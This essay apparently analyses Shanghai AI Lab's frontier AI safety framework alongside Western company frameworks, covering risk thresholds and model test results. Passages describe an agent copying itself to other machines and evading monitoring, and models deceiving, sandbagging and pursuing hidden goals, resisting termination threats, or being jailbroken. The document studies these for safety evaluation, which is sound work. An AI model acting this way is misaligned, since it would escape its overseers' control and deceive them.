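Chinese institutions have recognized the danger. At the same 2025 conference, CAICT's head, Yu Xiaohui, warned that people could misuse advanced AI for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and the national guidance of that September discussed nuclear knowledge at some length. But official attention is uneven. Concordia AI's newsletter *AI Safety in China #24* describes a central government white paper that raises AI-driven risks when discussing chemicals but not in its sections on nuclear, biological and cyber issues. The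 newsletter suggests that the government may simply have wanted to highlight China's role in an international workshop on AI and chemical safety.

The omission probably reflects a judgment about where a model helps most. Someone who wants a nuclear bomb needs enriched uranium or plutonium, which a chatbot cannot supply. Testing is also difficult, because the people who know which answers would be dangerous are mostly bound by secrecy. These are reasonable grounds for giving nuclear weapons a low priority, but they apply less well to radiological weapons. A "dirty bomb" spreads radioactive material with ordinary explosives and needs no enriched uranium, so advice on obtaining and handling the material could matter more. A developer could comply with the current red lines without testing its model on either type of weapon.

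### Short lists and long lists

For each risk on its list, a developer needs a plausible account of how the harm would happen, experts who understand it, a test that measures the relevant ability, and a rule for what to do with the result. This work is the main argument for a short list. *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (2025), which compares safety frameworks with international risk management standards, includes predefined risks among the concrete mechanisms that these frameworks have introduced. Outsiders can use a fixed list to check whether a company tested for everything on it.

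Longer lists of risks leave out less but are harder to act on. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* sorts risks by impact into five groups: misuse and crime, information integrity, critical systems, social cognition and structure, and catastrophic and existential risks. These cover far more risks than the company frameworks do. But it is hard to imagine a pre-release test that could show whether a model was safe for "social cognition", and harder still to say what result should stop the release.

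The Shanghai framework lists four broad categories of risk but sets red lines for only some of the risks in them. I think of the risks with red lines as a separate, shorter list, and only that list has consequences.

OpenAI's research categories are a useful middle option. The company does not include nuclear and radiological risks, replication or sandbagging among its tracked risks, but it has at least publicly named them as subjects to study. The Shanghai framework could do the same for collusion and accidents by asking developers to work on a test before anyone sets a red line. The Lab chose not to rate collusion, which suggests that the science is still roughly at the stage of developing a test.

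### Risks that nobody has named

Even a long list of risks includes only those its writers have thought of. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found that most providers score near zero on commitments to identify previously unknown risks. Their frameworks focus on predefined categories such as CBRN and cyber offence, and describe no process for detecting new threats.

This result is awkward for the industry because these frameworks are partly meant to prepare companies for what has not yet emerged, as the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) confirms. Setting a threshold for an ability that no model has yet prepares a company only for a danger it already expects. It would not help with, say, a new kind of fraud that becomes possible only when millions of people let AI agents handle their money.

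The EU Code goes further by requiring signatories to follow a structured process for identifying other systemic risks, in addition to considering the four it specifies. They have to look at information that does not depend on the particular model, and at the model's capabilities, propensities (what it tends to do) and affordances (what its tools and access allow it to do). METR's sample framework follows the same pattern, with four primary categories and a step for identifying additional risks. Companies that commit to such a process can still miss risks, but they break their commitment if they skip it.

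The Shanghai framework has some of what it would need to do better than the Western companies. With E-T-C analysis, a developer can produce new scenarios by taking a known capability and asking what would happen in a different environment or with a different threat source. Tse and colleagues include emergent behaviour, which arises from complex interactions between AI and its surroundings, as a possible threat source. They also suggest watching for abuse of comparable models and sharing early warnings, which could reveal kinds of misuse that nobody predicted.

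The commitment to search is much weaker. In the open-weight framework, Tse and colleagues promise to update their taxonomy "as new risks emerge", and to add loss of control and systemic risks if evidence shows that open release makes them worse. This doesn't require developers to look for new risks, and a risk may first become apparent when it hurts people. On this evidence, the Shanghai approach would probably score only slightly above zero in a study like the December 2025 one.

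It also leaves open who should handle a danger that fits none of the areas with red lines. Suppose a tester at Zhipu notices one a week before a model's release. The tester could report it to a manager, to Concordia AI or to a regulator. A template could deal with this in a few lines by asking each developer to appoint someone who looks for unlisted risks and can delay a release while the company works out how serious a new one is.

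## Setting the thresholds

Once a developer has listed its risks, it has to decide how much of each it will accept. Tse and colleagues say these thresholds determine the developer's later decisions about release, access and safeguards. The Shanghai framework defines its red lines as outcomes and uses yellow lines as early warnings, whereas most Western companies set their thresholds by capability.

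Before release, a developer can test whether a model finds the mistakes in a laboratory procedure, but not whether someone will use the model to start an epidemic. Most of the work in setting a threshold is therefore identifying a measurable ability that could lead to the outcome people fear.

### The 45-degree line

Both lines go back to the 45-degree law, which Shanghai AI Lab set out in *Towards AI-45° Law* (Yang, Lu and colleagues), a position paper dated December 24, 2024. The paper draws the law as a graph with capability on the horizontal axis and safety on the vertical one. Developers don't have to stay exactly on the diagonal, but the paper describes the field as far below it, because developers mostly add safety measures after they have built a model and found its weaknesses. It calls the result "crippled AI", meaning systems that are powerful but fragile.

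The red lines lie at the lower right of the graph, where capability is high and safety is low. This region represents irreversible and catastrophic outcomes. The paper takes five examples of red lines from an international group of scientists. A model needs only basic testing until it crosses the yellow line, which comes before the red lines. After that, it needs more rigorous checks and safety procedures.

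Yang and colleagues wanted the yellow line to "complement and extend" policies like Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. In practice, it serves almost the same purpose as Anthropic's capability thresholds, since both tie stronger safeguards to a level of ability. The main addition is the graph's vertical axis, along which a developer can move a model away from the red region by making it safer, without making it less capable.

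The graph doesn't work as a measuring instrument because a 45-degree angle is meaningful only if both axes have comparable units, and neither axis has units. Doubling the safety scale could move a model from one side of the diagonal to the other, even though the model hadn't changed. There is also no reason to think that safety and capability should improve at the same rate. A small gain in capability may call for a large gain in safety if it makes a model able to help with a pathogen. The law is more useful as a reason to ask a company that has just released a better model what it did for safety in the meantime.

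### What a red line is

By July 2025, the definition of a red line had changed from a region on a graph to a real-world outcome. Shanghai AI Lab's first test report describes red lines as "unacceptable outcomes", and yellow lines as "concrete threat scenarios" that could contribute to them. Version 2.0 seems to keep these definitions, since Tse and colleagues summarise it in nearly the same words.

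Western authors sometimes use "red line" differently. In *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024), it is the point at which a developer must pause and work out how to make a system safe before going further. In the Shanghai sense, a red line describes a harm, and the instruction to suspend release comes later in the cycle.

The Shanghai definition treats a red line as an outcome, but a model in a laboratory cannot "cross" an outcome that hasn't happened. When the Lab reports that no model has crossed a red line, it must mean roughly that the outcome isn't likely enough to worry about, given what the model can do and how people are likely to use it. Every red line therefore involves a judgment about probability.

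Version 2.0 sets out the red lines for its five areas in four tables. Their biggest limitation is that the framework concentrates on active loss of control, in which an AI system works against the people in charge. It has much less on passive loss of control, in which people hand over more and more decisions until they can no longer take them back.

The biological red line shows how general the wording can be. Zhang and colleagues quote it from version 1.0 as "lowering barriers to acquiring and proliferating harmful biological agents". This describes a step towards a final harm, such as a number of deaths, rather than the harm itself. It also doesn't specify whose barriers have to fall or how far, so a literal reading would include a good microbiology textbook.

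Version 1.0 attached tests to this red line, including WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions on hazardous biology, and LAB-Bench, which covers practical research tasks. Zhang and colleagues see this as a direct link between measuring capability and planning for emergencies. The link holds only if someone also decides which score means that the barriers no longer work. A test score measures only the model, but whether a barrier works also depends on who is trying to get past it and what other resources they have.

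### From an outcome to a yellow line

The framework uses E-T-C analysis (environment, threat source, capability) to turn a broad red line into something more specific. The example below is self-replication, one of the Lab's loss-of-control areas, and its details are only illustrative.

The analysis starts with an unacceptable outcome, such as copies of an AI system running on computers that nobody can find or shut down.

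The developer then describes a scenario that could lead there. The deployment environment includes the field in which people use the model, the rules that apply, the infrastructure it depends on and the oversight it gets. Suppose a company uses an AI agent to maintain its own computer systems. The agent can access the files containing its trained parameters and start programs on other machines, and staff review only a small part of what it does.

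The threat source is whatever sets off the harm. It could be the model itself, if training has left it with a goal that a shutdown would prevent it from achieving. It could also be a customer who orders the agent to copy itself, or an engineer who carelessly sets up automatic backups. Each source produces a different scenario and calls for different safeguards. For example, checking customers' identities may stop a malicious customer but not a misaligned model.

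Tse and colleagues next define the enabling capability as what the model can do without additional safeguards. They pay particular attention to "bottleneck" capabilities, which most directly determine whether the harm can happen. To replicate itself, the agent has to move its parameters, program code and the software it runs on to another machine, and get the copy working. To stay out of reach, it would also have to find suitable hardware and keep it.

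It isn't obvious which of these is the bottleneck. Copying files is routine for an agent that works with software. Getting a large model to run on an unfamiliar machine is harder, and a model with hundreds of billions of parameters needs a group of specialised processors. The Lab chose to test whether the agent can deploy a complete working copy. If the hardware is the main obstacle, a model could pass this test and still be a long way from the outcome.

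Finally, the bottleneck becomes the yellow line, which the agent crosses if it installs a working copy of itself on another machine without help in a controlled test. This is a good threshold because the copy either runs or it doesn't. Crossing it is only a warning, since the testers provide the opportunity and usually the instruction to self-copy. Crossing the red line would also require an environment that allows self-copying and a threat source that exploits it.

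Unlike a plain capability threshold, this approach also considers the model's environment. If the company moves the parameters to a place the agent cannot reach, the scenario becomes much less likely, even though the model is as capable as before. This is realistic, but a company with a very capable model could keep claiming that its environment is secure, and outsiders would rarely be able to check.

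For complicated scenarios, the framework recommends established engineering methods. A fault tree starts with the bad outcome and works backwards through everything that has to go wrong. An event tree starts with a cause and follows its consequences. Other methods let a developer update a probability when new evidence arrives, such as testers trying and failing to make the model misbehave.

These methods can greatly understate AI risks if they treat related events as independent. Suppose the self-replication scenario requires three things: the model tries to copy itself, the monitoring misses it, and the copy finds hardware. If each has a probability of one in ten and they are independent, the probability of all three is one in a thousand. But a model good enough to find hardware may also be good at avoiding the monitoring, and may be more likely to try. If the three events always occurred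 together, the probability would be one in ten, and a fault tree that assumed independence would understate it by a factor of 100.

Western companies have a similar procedure. The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) recommends mapping the pathways from a model to severe outcomes, and narrowing broad catastrophes down to specific ones where AI would be useful to an adversary. That wording fits misuse best. E-T-C analysis has a broader idea of a threat source, so it can analyze a careless engineer or a misaligned model in the same way as a terrorist.

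### Western thresholds for biological weapons

Under the EU Code of Practice, companies should set clear and measurable thresholds for each systemic risk. The Future of Life Institute's *Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) compares that requirement with company frameworks, including the four Western ones in the table below. Anthropic has since updated its framework to version 3.4, Meta to version 2 and Google DeepMind to version 3.1. The table shows the thresholds as worded in 2025, when the first Shanghai framework came out. Where a company has several levels, the table shows the lowest.

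| Framework | Version | The biological threshold, in paraphrase | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shanghai framework | 1.0, July 2025 | The model lowers barriers to acquiring and spreading harmful biological agents | Outcome |
| Anthropic | 2.2, May 14, 2025 | The model can significantly help people with a basic technical background to make or obtain such weapons and use them | Capability |
| OpenAI | 2, April 15, 2025 | The model gives novices meaningful help, compared with the tools of 2021, that enables them to create a known biological threat | Capability |
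| Google DeepMind | 3.0, September 22, 2025 | The model helps actors with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm on a severe scale | Capability, judged by expected harm |
| Meta | 1.1, July 14, 2025 | The model would uniquely enable a scenario in which less skilled actors get hold of biological weapons | Outcome |

All four companies specify who receives the help, which the Shanghai red line leaves open. This matters for testing because a model that helps a professor of virology may be no use to someone with a first degree in chemistry. A model could also help the chemistry graduate but not the professor, who may already know everything it can offer.

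OpenAI also sets a baseline, the tools available in 2021. A threshold based on how much a model helps is incomplete without a baseline, because help is always relative to something else. A developer could improve the Shanghai wording on both points in one sentence.

Meta's approach is the closest to the Shanghai framework, because it also starts from an outcome and works back through scenarios. In December 2025 the Future of Life Institute found that Meta was the only company it had graded that used outcome-based thresholds. The institute also thought that Meta had set the trigger for safeguards too high. One might think so partly because Meta's threshold requires its model to "uniquely" enable the outcome. If an attacker could get the same help from another model, Meta's model wouldn't meet the threshold, however dangerous it is.

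Google DeepMind has the closest equivalent to a yellow line. According to Start Motion Media's *Inside DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework* (2025, since updated), version 3.1 of the framework came out on April 17, 2026. Its main thresholds, called Critical Capability Levels, mark where a model could cause severe harm if it had no safeguards. Lower alert thresholds give the company early warning. A yellow line in the Shanghai framework marks the bottleneck capability on which a scenario depends, as a Critical Capability Level does, but it is also supposed to provide the early warning. A developer that waits until that capability is complete may get its warning rather late.

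### Deaths, dollars and test scores

Some frameworks include numbers. Version 2 of OpenAI's framework defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage. Zhang and colleagues set a much lower threshold for a catastrophe, at dozens of casualties or billions of dollars. Their threshold matches both the most serious tier in China's natural disaster relief plan and the definition in California's SB 53. An AI incident could therefore reach China's most serious disaster tier without meeting OpenAI's definition of severe harm.

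A Chinese template could take its number from the tiers in the disaster plan, which officials already know. A red line such as "an event in the top tier" would be much clearer than one based on lowered barriers, but it would specify only how bad an outcome has to be, not how likely.

Other numerical thresholds are test scores. METR finds that xAI and Magic rely heavily on quantitative benchmarks, unlike most other companies. Under its August 2025 framework, xAI accepts a model for release if the model answers fewer than one in twenty restricted queries on dangerous subjects. Anyone can check that figure, but it is a poor measure of risk. An attacker can ask twenty times, and one correct answer about a crucial step may help them more than a hundred harmless ones.

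A numerical threshold isn't automatically better than one described in words. The best thresholds would probably measure what a person achieves with the model, because that is close to the harm, but such studies are slow and expensive. Test scores are cheaper to get, but they can easily fail to reflect the harm.

### Words that no test can settle

Take Anthropic's phrase "significantly help". A developer could recruit two groups of novices, give one group the model and the other an ordinary search engine, and have both work on a harmless task that resembles the dangerous one. Suppose 30% of the first group succeed and 20% of the second. The experiment has measured the help at ten percentage points. It cannot tell the company whether ten points is significant. (A statistician can say whether the difference is likely to be chance, but that is another meaning of the word.)

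OpenAI's "meaningful" has the same problem. In each case somebody has to choose a number before the results come in.

Shanghai AI Lab had trouble turning its own test scores into a clear answer about the threshold. In July 2025 it said it could not rule out that most of the models it had tested belonged in the yellow zone for biological and chemical risks, and that it would need detailed threat modelling and a deeper assessment to say more.

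Developers have some good reasons for vague wording. The science is young, and a company that commits to an exact figure may find a year later that the figure measures the wrong thing. A published threshold also gives a company an incentive to train its model to score just below it. Even *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks*, which is critical of the companies, accepts that leaving room for discretion may be pragmatic while so much is technically uncertain.

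These reasons are a better case for a provisional number than for no number. A company could publish a figure, explain it, and change it openly when the evidence changed. China's April 2025 national standard on generative AI services, GB/T 45654-2025, already sets quantitative thresholds for evaluating models and covers 31 categories of risk, such as discrimination and unreliable service. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that Chinese regulators would be willing to set capability-based standards too.

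### Thresholds that move

A threshold that depends on a comparison with other models can also fail without anyone rewriting it. Suppose each new model raises an attacker's chance of success by a tenth compared with the best model already available. Every developer can truthfully report a small increase. After ten releases, the chance is about 2.6 times its starting value (1.1<sup>10</sup>), although no single release has crossed the threshold. Tse and colleagues recognise this problem and want developers to review from time to time whether the trend has shifted the appropriate threshold for release.

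Several companies measure risk against their competitors, and *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* warns that this could weaken standards across the industry. Version 2 of OpenAI's framework, for example, allows the company to adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. This is understandable, since holding back alone may not make the world much safer. But if every company has the same clause, one company's release without safeguards could lead all the others to loosen their requirements.

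OpenAI's 2021 baseline works the opposite way. The tools of 2021 don't improve, so small gains in capability add up until a model crosses the threshold. But the baseline also becomes less realistic every year. A model could cross the threshold by offering help that anyone can already get elsewhere, and OpenAI would have to add safeguards that protect nobody. For severe risks, unnecessary safeguards seem better than missing a gradual increase in danger.

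Thresholds based on benchmarks go out of date even faster. In 2024 Magic, a small American company that builds coding models, said it would start full tests for dangerous capabilities once its models passed 50% on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems. A year later, Shanghai AI Lab measured 86.8% for Qwen-3-8b, an Alibaba model with only eight billion parameters. A threshold that a small model passes so easily no longer identifies dangerous models. Magic's threshold only triggers more testing, so the result is wasted effort. But if a company used the same threshold to decide whether to release a model, the rule would soon be unworkable, and the company would be under pressure to drop it.

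The EU Code has a partial remedy. Zhang and colleagues report that it requires companies to define risk tiers by measurable capabilities, include at least one tier that no current model has reached, and estimate when their models might exceed the highest tier. The Shanghai framework could adopt the same rule for its yellow lines, which would stay useful for longer if each area had more than one.

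### Has anyone defined a tolerance?

In risk management, an organisation's risk tolerance is the most risk it will accept, and a complete one specifies both the severity and the probability of harm. In December 2025, *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a study by the research organisation SaferAI, applied that standard to ten Western companies, South Korea's Naver and Abu Dhabi's G42. All twelve scored below 25% on defining a tolerance. Their thresholds often relied on words like "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable condition.

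The standard is demanding because it comes from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, which have decades of accident records. No comparable record exists for AI catastrophes. Developers also could not meet the standard just by copying their rivals. SaferAI calculated that a company matching the best practice of any competitor on every point would score only 39% on risk analysis and evaluation, the part that includes thresholds. That was the lowest figure of the four parts.

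The study gives two reasons why an explicit tolerance would still be worth having. Without one, a company indirectly decides how much risk is acceptable through its choice of safeguards, and outsiders cannot examine that decision. If the tolerance is written down, people will also notice when the company accepts more risk than before.

SaferAI didn't grade the Shanghai framework, which isn't a company policy. Judging by its biological red line, it would probably score in the same range. One advantage is that it starts from outcomes, so it at least tries to describe the harm. Another is that its yellow lines provide the safety margin recommended in the study. But it doesn't put a number on the severity, and it omits probability.

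Calling an outcome "never acceptable" doesn't specify how much risk of it a developer will accept. Taken literally, the phrase means the risk must be zero, and no developer can show that a capable model has zero chance of contributing to a disaster. Anyone who releases such a model under the framework has accepted some probability above zero without stating it.

Other fields put figures on acceptable risk. Britain's Health and Safety Executive uses the same labels for the three zones as Tse and colleagues: "broadly acceptable", "tolerable" and "unacceptable". It treats a yearly risk of death of one in a million as broadly acceptable, and one in 10,000 as the most that a member of the public should normally have to bear. An AI developer's first figures would be little better than informed guesses, but they would give a tester at Zhipu or Alibaba something to compare a result with, and a reason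 to object when a manager calls the risk acceptable.

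## Testing models against the thresholds

Shanghai AI Lab has tested models against the yellow lines in two rounds, in July 2025 and February 2026. Concordia AI runs a platform that tracks the risks of new models, and published its first report for the third quarter of 2025. The weakest step in this work is assigning a model to a zone based on its test score.

### The first round, July 2025

Shanghai AI Lab tested 18 models that were available by July 10, 2025. Eight were from the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Alibaba, and ten were from Meta, Mistral, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The Lab chose older and newer versions from the same families, and both standard and reasoning models, to see whether risk grows with each generation and with the ability to reason at length.

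| Risk area | What the Lab tested | Zone in July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber offence | Hacking puzzles; complete attacks without human help | Green for all models |
| Biology and chemistry | Finding errors in laboratory procedures; hazardous knowledge; refusal of inappropriate requests | Yellow not ruled out for most models |
| Persuasion and manipulation | Shifting the opinion of a person or another model in dialogue | Yellow for most models |
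| Deception and scheming | Dishonesty under pressure; deliberate underperformance | Green for most, yellow for some reasoning models |
| Uncontrolled AI research | Secretly pursuing a goal other than the assigned one | Green for all models |
| Self-replication | Installing a working copy on other machines | Green for most, yellow for some reasoning models |
| Collusion | Several agents committing fraud together | Not rated |

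No model reached a red zone, but the Lab warned that safety scores in cyber offence, persuasion and collusion were gradually falling among newly released models. The zones don't show this decline because a model can become steadily more dangerous while remaining in the green zone.

The Lab put most of the 18 models in the yellow zone for persuasion, which calls for stronger safeguards and controlled deployment. But 13 of the 18 had open weights, so anyone could already download them.

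### A hacking test from start to finish

For its capture-the-flag test, the Lab used CyBench, a public set of 40 tasks from professional-level competitions. In these competitions, players break into a computer system to find a hidden piece of text, the "flag".

The Lab first described the threat with E-T-C analysis. The threat source was a criminal with some technical knowledge who used a model to attack known weaknesses faster and more precisely. For the environment, the Lab gave each model a simulated computer with hacking tools, unrestricted internet access and permission to install more software. The capability combined security knowledge with general skill in reasoning, coding and using tools.

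The Lab told the model that it was a skilled security professional and a top player. For each task, the Lab used the harder of two descriptions. In one example, the harder description gives only a file name and a network address, while the easier one adds that the target accepts only certain inputs and that the player should exploit this.

The model then repeatedly formed a hypothesis, ran a command or a short program, and read the result. It had a limit of 30 messages and three attempts to submit the flag. The Lab ran each task once and counted it as solved if any submission was right.

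The table gives the results for seven of the models, with their scores on CyberMetric, a test of security knowledge, for comparison.

| Model | Developer | Tasks solved, of 40 | Success rate | Knowledge score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | DeepSeek | 10 | 25.0% | 94.6% |
| o4-mini | OpenAI | 9 | 22.5% | 90.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, without extended reasoning | Anthropic | 9 | 22.5% | 94.6% |
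| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Google | 8 | 20.0% | 88.8% |
| Qwen-3-32b | Alibaba | 7 | 17.5% | 88.4% |
| Llama-3.1-405b | Meta | 1 | 2.5% | 88.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8b | Meta | 0 | 0.0% | 83.0% |

The leading Chinese and Western models scored almost the same. DeepSeek's R1 came first by one task, which means little in a single run of 40 tasks. If those tasks were a random sample of all such tasks, R1's true success rate could plausibly be between about 14% and 40%.

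Knowledge scores were a poor predictor of hacking ability. Gemini 2.5 Flash and the largest Llama model had the same knowledge score, but Gemini solved eight times as many tasks. Reasoning mattered much more. Qwen-3-32b solved two tasks with its reasoning mode off and seven with it on, although its knowledge scores hardly changed.

The Lab also compared the models with human players, based on how long the first human team took to solve each task in the original competition. All but two of the tasks the models solved had taken people less than 11 minutes. The other two had taken 42 and 132 minutes, which the Lab saw as a possible first sign that the best models were exceeding this limit.

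The Lab gave models a single run with 30 messages in this test, but 75 messages and five tries at each task in its test of general ability as an assistant. This test therefore probably understates what a patient attacker could do, since an attacker who fails can try again. A model that solves a task one time in five will solve it at least once in five independent tries about 67% of the time (1 − 0.8<sup>5</sup>).

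The same limit may explain another of the Lab's findings. Of the 90 successes across all models and settings, 83 came with the first flag submitted, and the Lab concluded that models generally cannot correct their own mistakes. That may be true, but a model that needs several rounds to notice an error and start again is also the most likely to run out of messages.

### From a score to a zone

A model is green if it stays below every yellow line, yellow if it crosses one, and red if it crosses a red line. Applying this rule to a test requires a score that marks the yellow line, but the Lab's discussion of the capture-the-flag results doesn't give a success rate at which a model would turn yellow.

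The Lab combined each model's results into a capability score between 0 and 1, and subtracted the CyBench success rate from 1 to get a safety score. R1, with a success rate of 0.25, has a safety score of 0.75. Models with capability scores below 0.4 posed almost no risk on this test, and risk was clearly higher among models scoring above 0.8. The green zone for cyber offence is presumably based on this pattern, the 11-minute ceiling and the second cyber experiment, in which models had to carry out whole attacks.

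Neither score is suitable as a fixed threshold. The capability score is relative to the other models in the study, because the Lab rescaled every benchmark with the formula (score − lowest score) / (highest score − lowest score). GPT-4o scored 51.0 on the programming benchmark LiveCodeBench, where the group's scores ranged from 19.8 to 91.8, so its rescaled score is 0.43. If the Lab had left out the weakest model, the lowest score would have been 34.0 and GPT-4o's rescaled score would have been 0.29. A capability score of 0.8 in one round therefore can't be compared with 0.8 in the next.

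A deeper problem is that the safety score is higher for models that are worse at hacking. The Lab found that more capable models were less safe and called this an inherent trade-off, but the score's definition largely guarantees that result. A capable model could score as safe only by refusing to take part, and it has little reason to refuse because the instructions present the exercise as a legitimate competition. The score also fits oddly with the Lab's 45-degree law, which asks developers to raise safety and capability together.

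A rule written in advance could, for example, place a model in the yellow zone once it solves a task that took the first human team more than an hour. This would be clearer than a percentage because it refers to human skill. It would also have changed the outcome, since at least one model in July 2025 solved the task that had taken people 132 minutes. A single success could be luck, so the example doesn't prove that the Lab chose the wrong zone, but it shows how much the result depends on the choice of rule, which the scores don't determine.

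### Biology, and what Anthropic and OpenAI decided

The Lab's uncertain conclusions about biology and chemistry resembled those of Western developers at the time. According to the November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report*, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind could no longer rule out that their newest models might help people make biological weapons.

In May 2025 Anthropic applied its stricter "ASL-3" safeguards to Claude Opus 4 as a precaution, though it had not established that the model crossed its threshold. In July OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent as having "High" capability in biology, though it also lacked definitive evidence that the system could help a novice do severe harm.

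The conclusions seem similar but concern different models. The Lab tested Claude Sonnet 4, a smaller model than Opus 4 that Anthropic released on the same day under its ordinary safeguards. It also tested o4-mini, which OpenAI had judged in April to be below its High threshold. If these two were among the "most models" that might be yellow, the Lab was more cautious about them than their developers.

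The evidence also differed. The Lab's tests of hazardous knowledge measure what a model knows and whether it refuses. Anthropic asks whether a model can help people with little expertise carry out the central steps of making a biological weapon. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), Anthropic's tests for Claude Sonnet 4.5 later that year included long virology tasks, which it developed with the biosecurity organisation SecureBio. These tasks are closer to the harm than tests of knowledge are. But the Institute found no chemical tests for that model, while the Lab had tested all 18 of its models on chemistry.

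The largest difference is that Anthropic and OpenAI each had a rule requiring safeguards for a particular product when the finding was "we cannot rule it out," while the Lab had no product to change.

### The second round, February 2026

Seven months later, Shanghai AI Lab published version 1.5, which tested 13 newer models. It covered a much broader range of Chinese models than before, with eight from Alibaba, ByteDance, Moonshot, MiniMax, Tencent and Zhipu. It included none from DeepSeek, whose R1 had solved the most hacking tasks in 2025. The Western models were GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro, Grok 4 and the small open-weight model Gemma 3.

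The Lab updated five areas but did not reassess biology and chemistry, the area with the least settled result in 2025. The summary table of risks also no longer has a column for zones. The update has more scenarios and more detail than the first round, but readers can't simply check whether a risk has moved from green to yellow.

**Cyber offence.** The Lab added 17 scenarios to PACEbench, its test of complete attacks, bringing it to 32 environments. In tests of this kind, a model may have to explore a network, develop its own attack tools and get past defences, rather than solve a single puzzle. For hacking puzzles, the Lab repeated its earlier finding that models quickly solve easy and medium tasks but fail at those that need long planning.

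The Lab also tried a defence called RvB, for "red team versus blue team", in which one side attacks a system and the other repairs it over repeated rounds. The Lab found that this made repairs more successful. This is one of the more practical results in the report because defenders can use it directly.

**Persuasion.** The Lab tested how well models persuade other models and found that newer reasoning models were significantly better at it than earlier generations. It then trained models to resist persuasion, which reduced the shift in their opinions by up to 62.36% without making them worse at other tasks. This training is useful when agents negotiate with one another, but it doesn't protect people from persuasive models.

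**Deception.** The new experiment concerned emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a small amount of bad material becomes dishonest in unrelated areas. The Lab found that 1–5% flawed data was enough to cause this, and that lowering the share made models only slightly more honest. It calls data cleaning a necessary first step but not a complete solution.

**Uncontrolled AI research.** In 2025 the Lab tested for hidden goals in this area. It later kept that test and added "misevolution", its name for what can go wrong when an agent changes itself through use. An agent may store an unsafe shortcut in its memory and reuse it later, or write a tool with a security flaw and keep using it. Reminding the agent to be safe gave only superficial protection.

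In a second addition, the Lab watched agents running on OpenClaw, a program for personal AI agents, as they took part in Moltbook, a social network for agents. The aim was to see whether they would pick up bad behaviour from other agents' posts. The Lab tentatively concluded that the interaction "may not lead to degradation of safety performance".

In the new self-replication scenario, the agent has limited computing resources and faces repeated threats of termination. This gives it a reason to copy itself, which makes the scenario closer than the 2025 test to the danger people worry about.

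The mitigations are the main advance over the first round, but their results are mixed. The Lab generally had the most success with well-defined technical problems, such as repairing software, and the least with problems caused by the model's own dispositions.

### Concordia AI's monitoring platform

A test round every seven months is slow when new models appear every few weeks. Concordia AI therefore built the Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform, which covers 15 leading developers worldwide and four domains: cyber offence, biological risks, chemical risks and loss of control. In its summary of the platform's first report, *10 key insights from the frontier ai risk monitoring*, Concordia AI describes the platform as the first in China to focus on catastrophic risks.

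Each model gets a capability score, for what it could do in a dangerous field, and a safety score, for behavior such as refusing harmful requests and being honest. The platform's risk index draws on both, so a model is most worrying if it is highly capable and has weak safeguards. The summary doesn't give the formula, which determines how much good safeguards can offset dangerous capabilities. Two reasonable formulas could rank the same models differently.

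In the year to the third quarter of 2025, the highest index recorded so far rose by 31% in cyber offence, 38% in biology, 17% in chemistry and 50% in loss of control. This measure is a running maximum, so it cannot fall, and one reckless release can raise it even if every other developer has improved.

The trends for individual families are more useful:

- The GPT and Claude models had low indices throughout, in all four domains.
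- DeepSeek, Qwen and MiniMax rose early and then fell in cyber offence, biology and chemistry.
- Tencent's Hunyuan rose steeply in biology.
- xAI's Grok rose sharply in loss of control.

The two safest model families were American, but so was one of the two whose risk grew fastest, and three Chinese developers had brought their risk indices down again, so the results didn't divide neatly between China and the West. These declines are encouraging because they suggest that a developer can reduce its models' risk within a few generations.

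Some of the underlying scores were alarming even in 2025. Four models, including o4-mini, beat human experts at finding errors in biological procedures. On one set of harmful biological requests, only 15% of models refused more than 80% of the requests, and 35% refused fewer than 20%. Concordia AI also tested 31 techniques for jailbreaking, or tricking a model into ignoring its safety training. Only the Claude and GPT families consistently scored above 80 out of 100. Only four models scored above 80 on an honesty test.

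Reasoning models were much more capable than other models but about as safe. Their higher capability alone makes them riskier under an index that combines capability and safety. This fits the Lab's finding that the yellow results for deception and self-replication came from reasoning models.

In May 2026, Concordia AI's report on the first quarter found that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety in loss of control had stagnated. This difference is plausible. A developer can train a model to refuse questions about pathogens, put a filter in front of it, and test the result with such questions. Nobody has an equally direct way to make a model honest when lying would help it achieve a goal.

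On July 19, 2026, Concordia AI launched version 2.0 of the platform at the World AI Conference. In August it reported that multiple models had crossed a key threshold and that risk indices had risen severalfold. The year before, the largest increase in any domain had been 50%.

The risk index can rise from one model to the next even when the safeguards improve. Suppose, for illustration, that the index were capability multiplied by the share of attacks that get past the safeguards. A model with a capability of 40 that let half of attacks through would score 20. A successor with a capability of 80 that let 40% through would score 32, which is 60% higher.

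A rise of several hundred per cent needs a bigger cause, and the new version of the platform may be part of it. When the tests or the formula change, old and new figures are comparable only if the old models are rescored under the new rules. The upward direction is still hard to dispute, because the indices had already reached record highs in 2025 and models have become far more capable since.

Concordia AI is not entirely neutral, because it advises the industry it evaluates. But it has published unflattering results for Chinese models, which is some evidence of impartiality.

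### How the tests can mislead

AI Frontiers was broadly right that the Lab's evaluations build on global best practices. The Lab ran its hacking test on Inspect, a tool from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), and used internationally known benchmarks. It therefore also inherited their weaknesses.

#### Public benchmarks

Questions in a public benchmark can end up in a model's training data, so the model may reproduce a memorized answer instead of working it out. CyBench tasks come from past competitions, and players often post their solutions online. The Lab's agents had unrestricted internet access, so they might also have looked some solutions up. Memorized or looked-up answers make models seem more dangerous than they are, while the short message limit has the opposite effect, and nobody knows which effect is larger.

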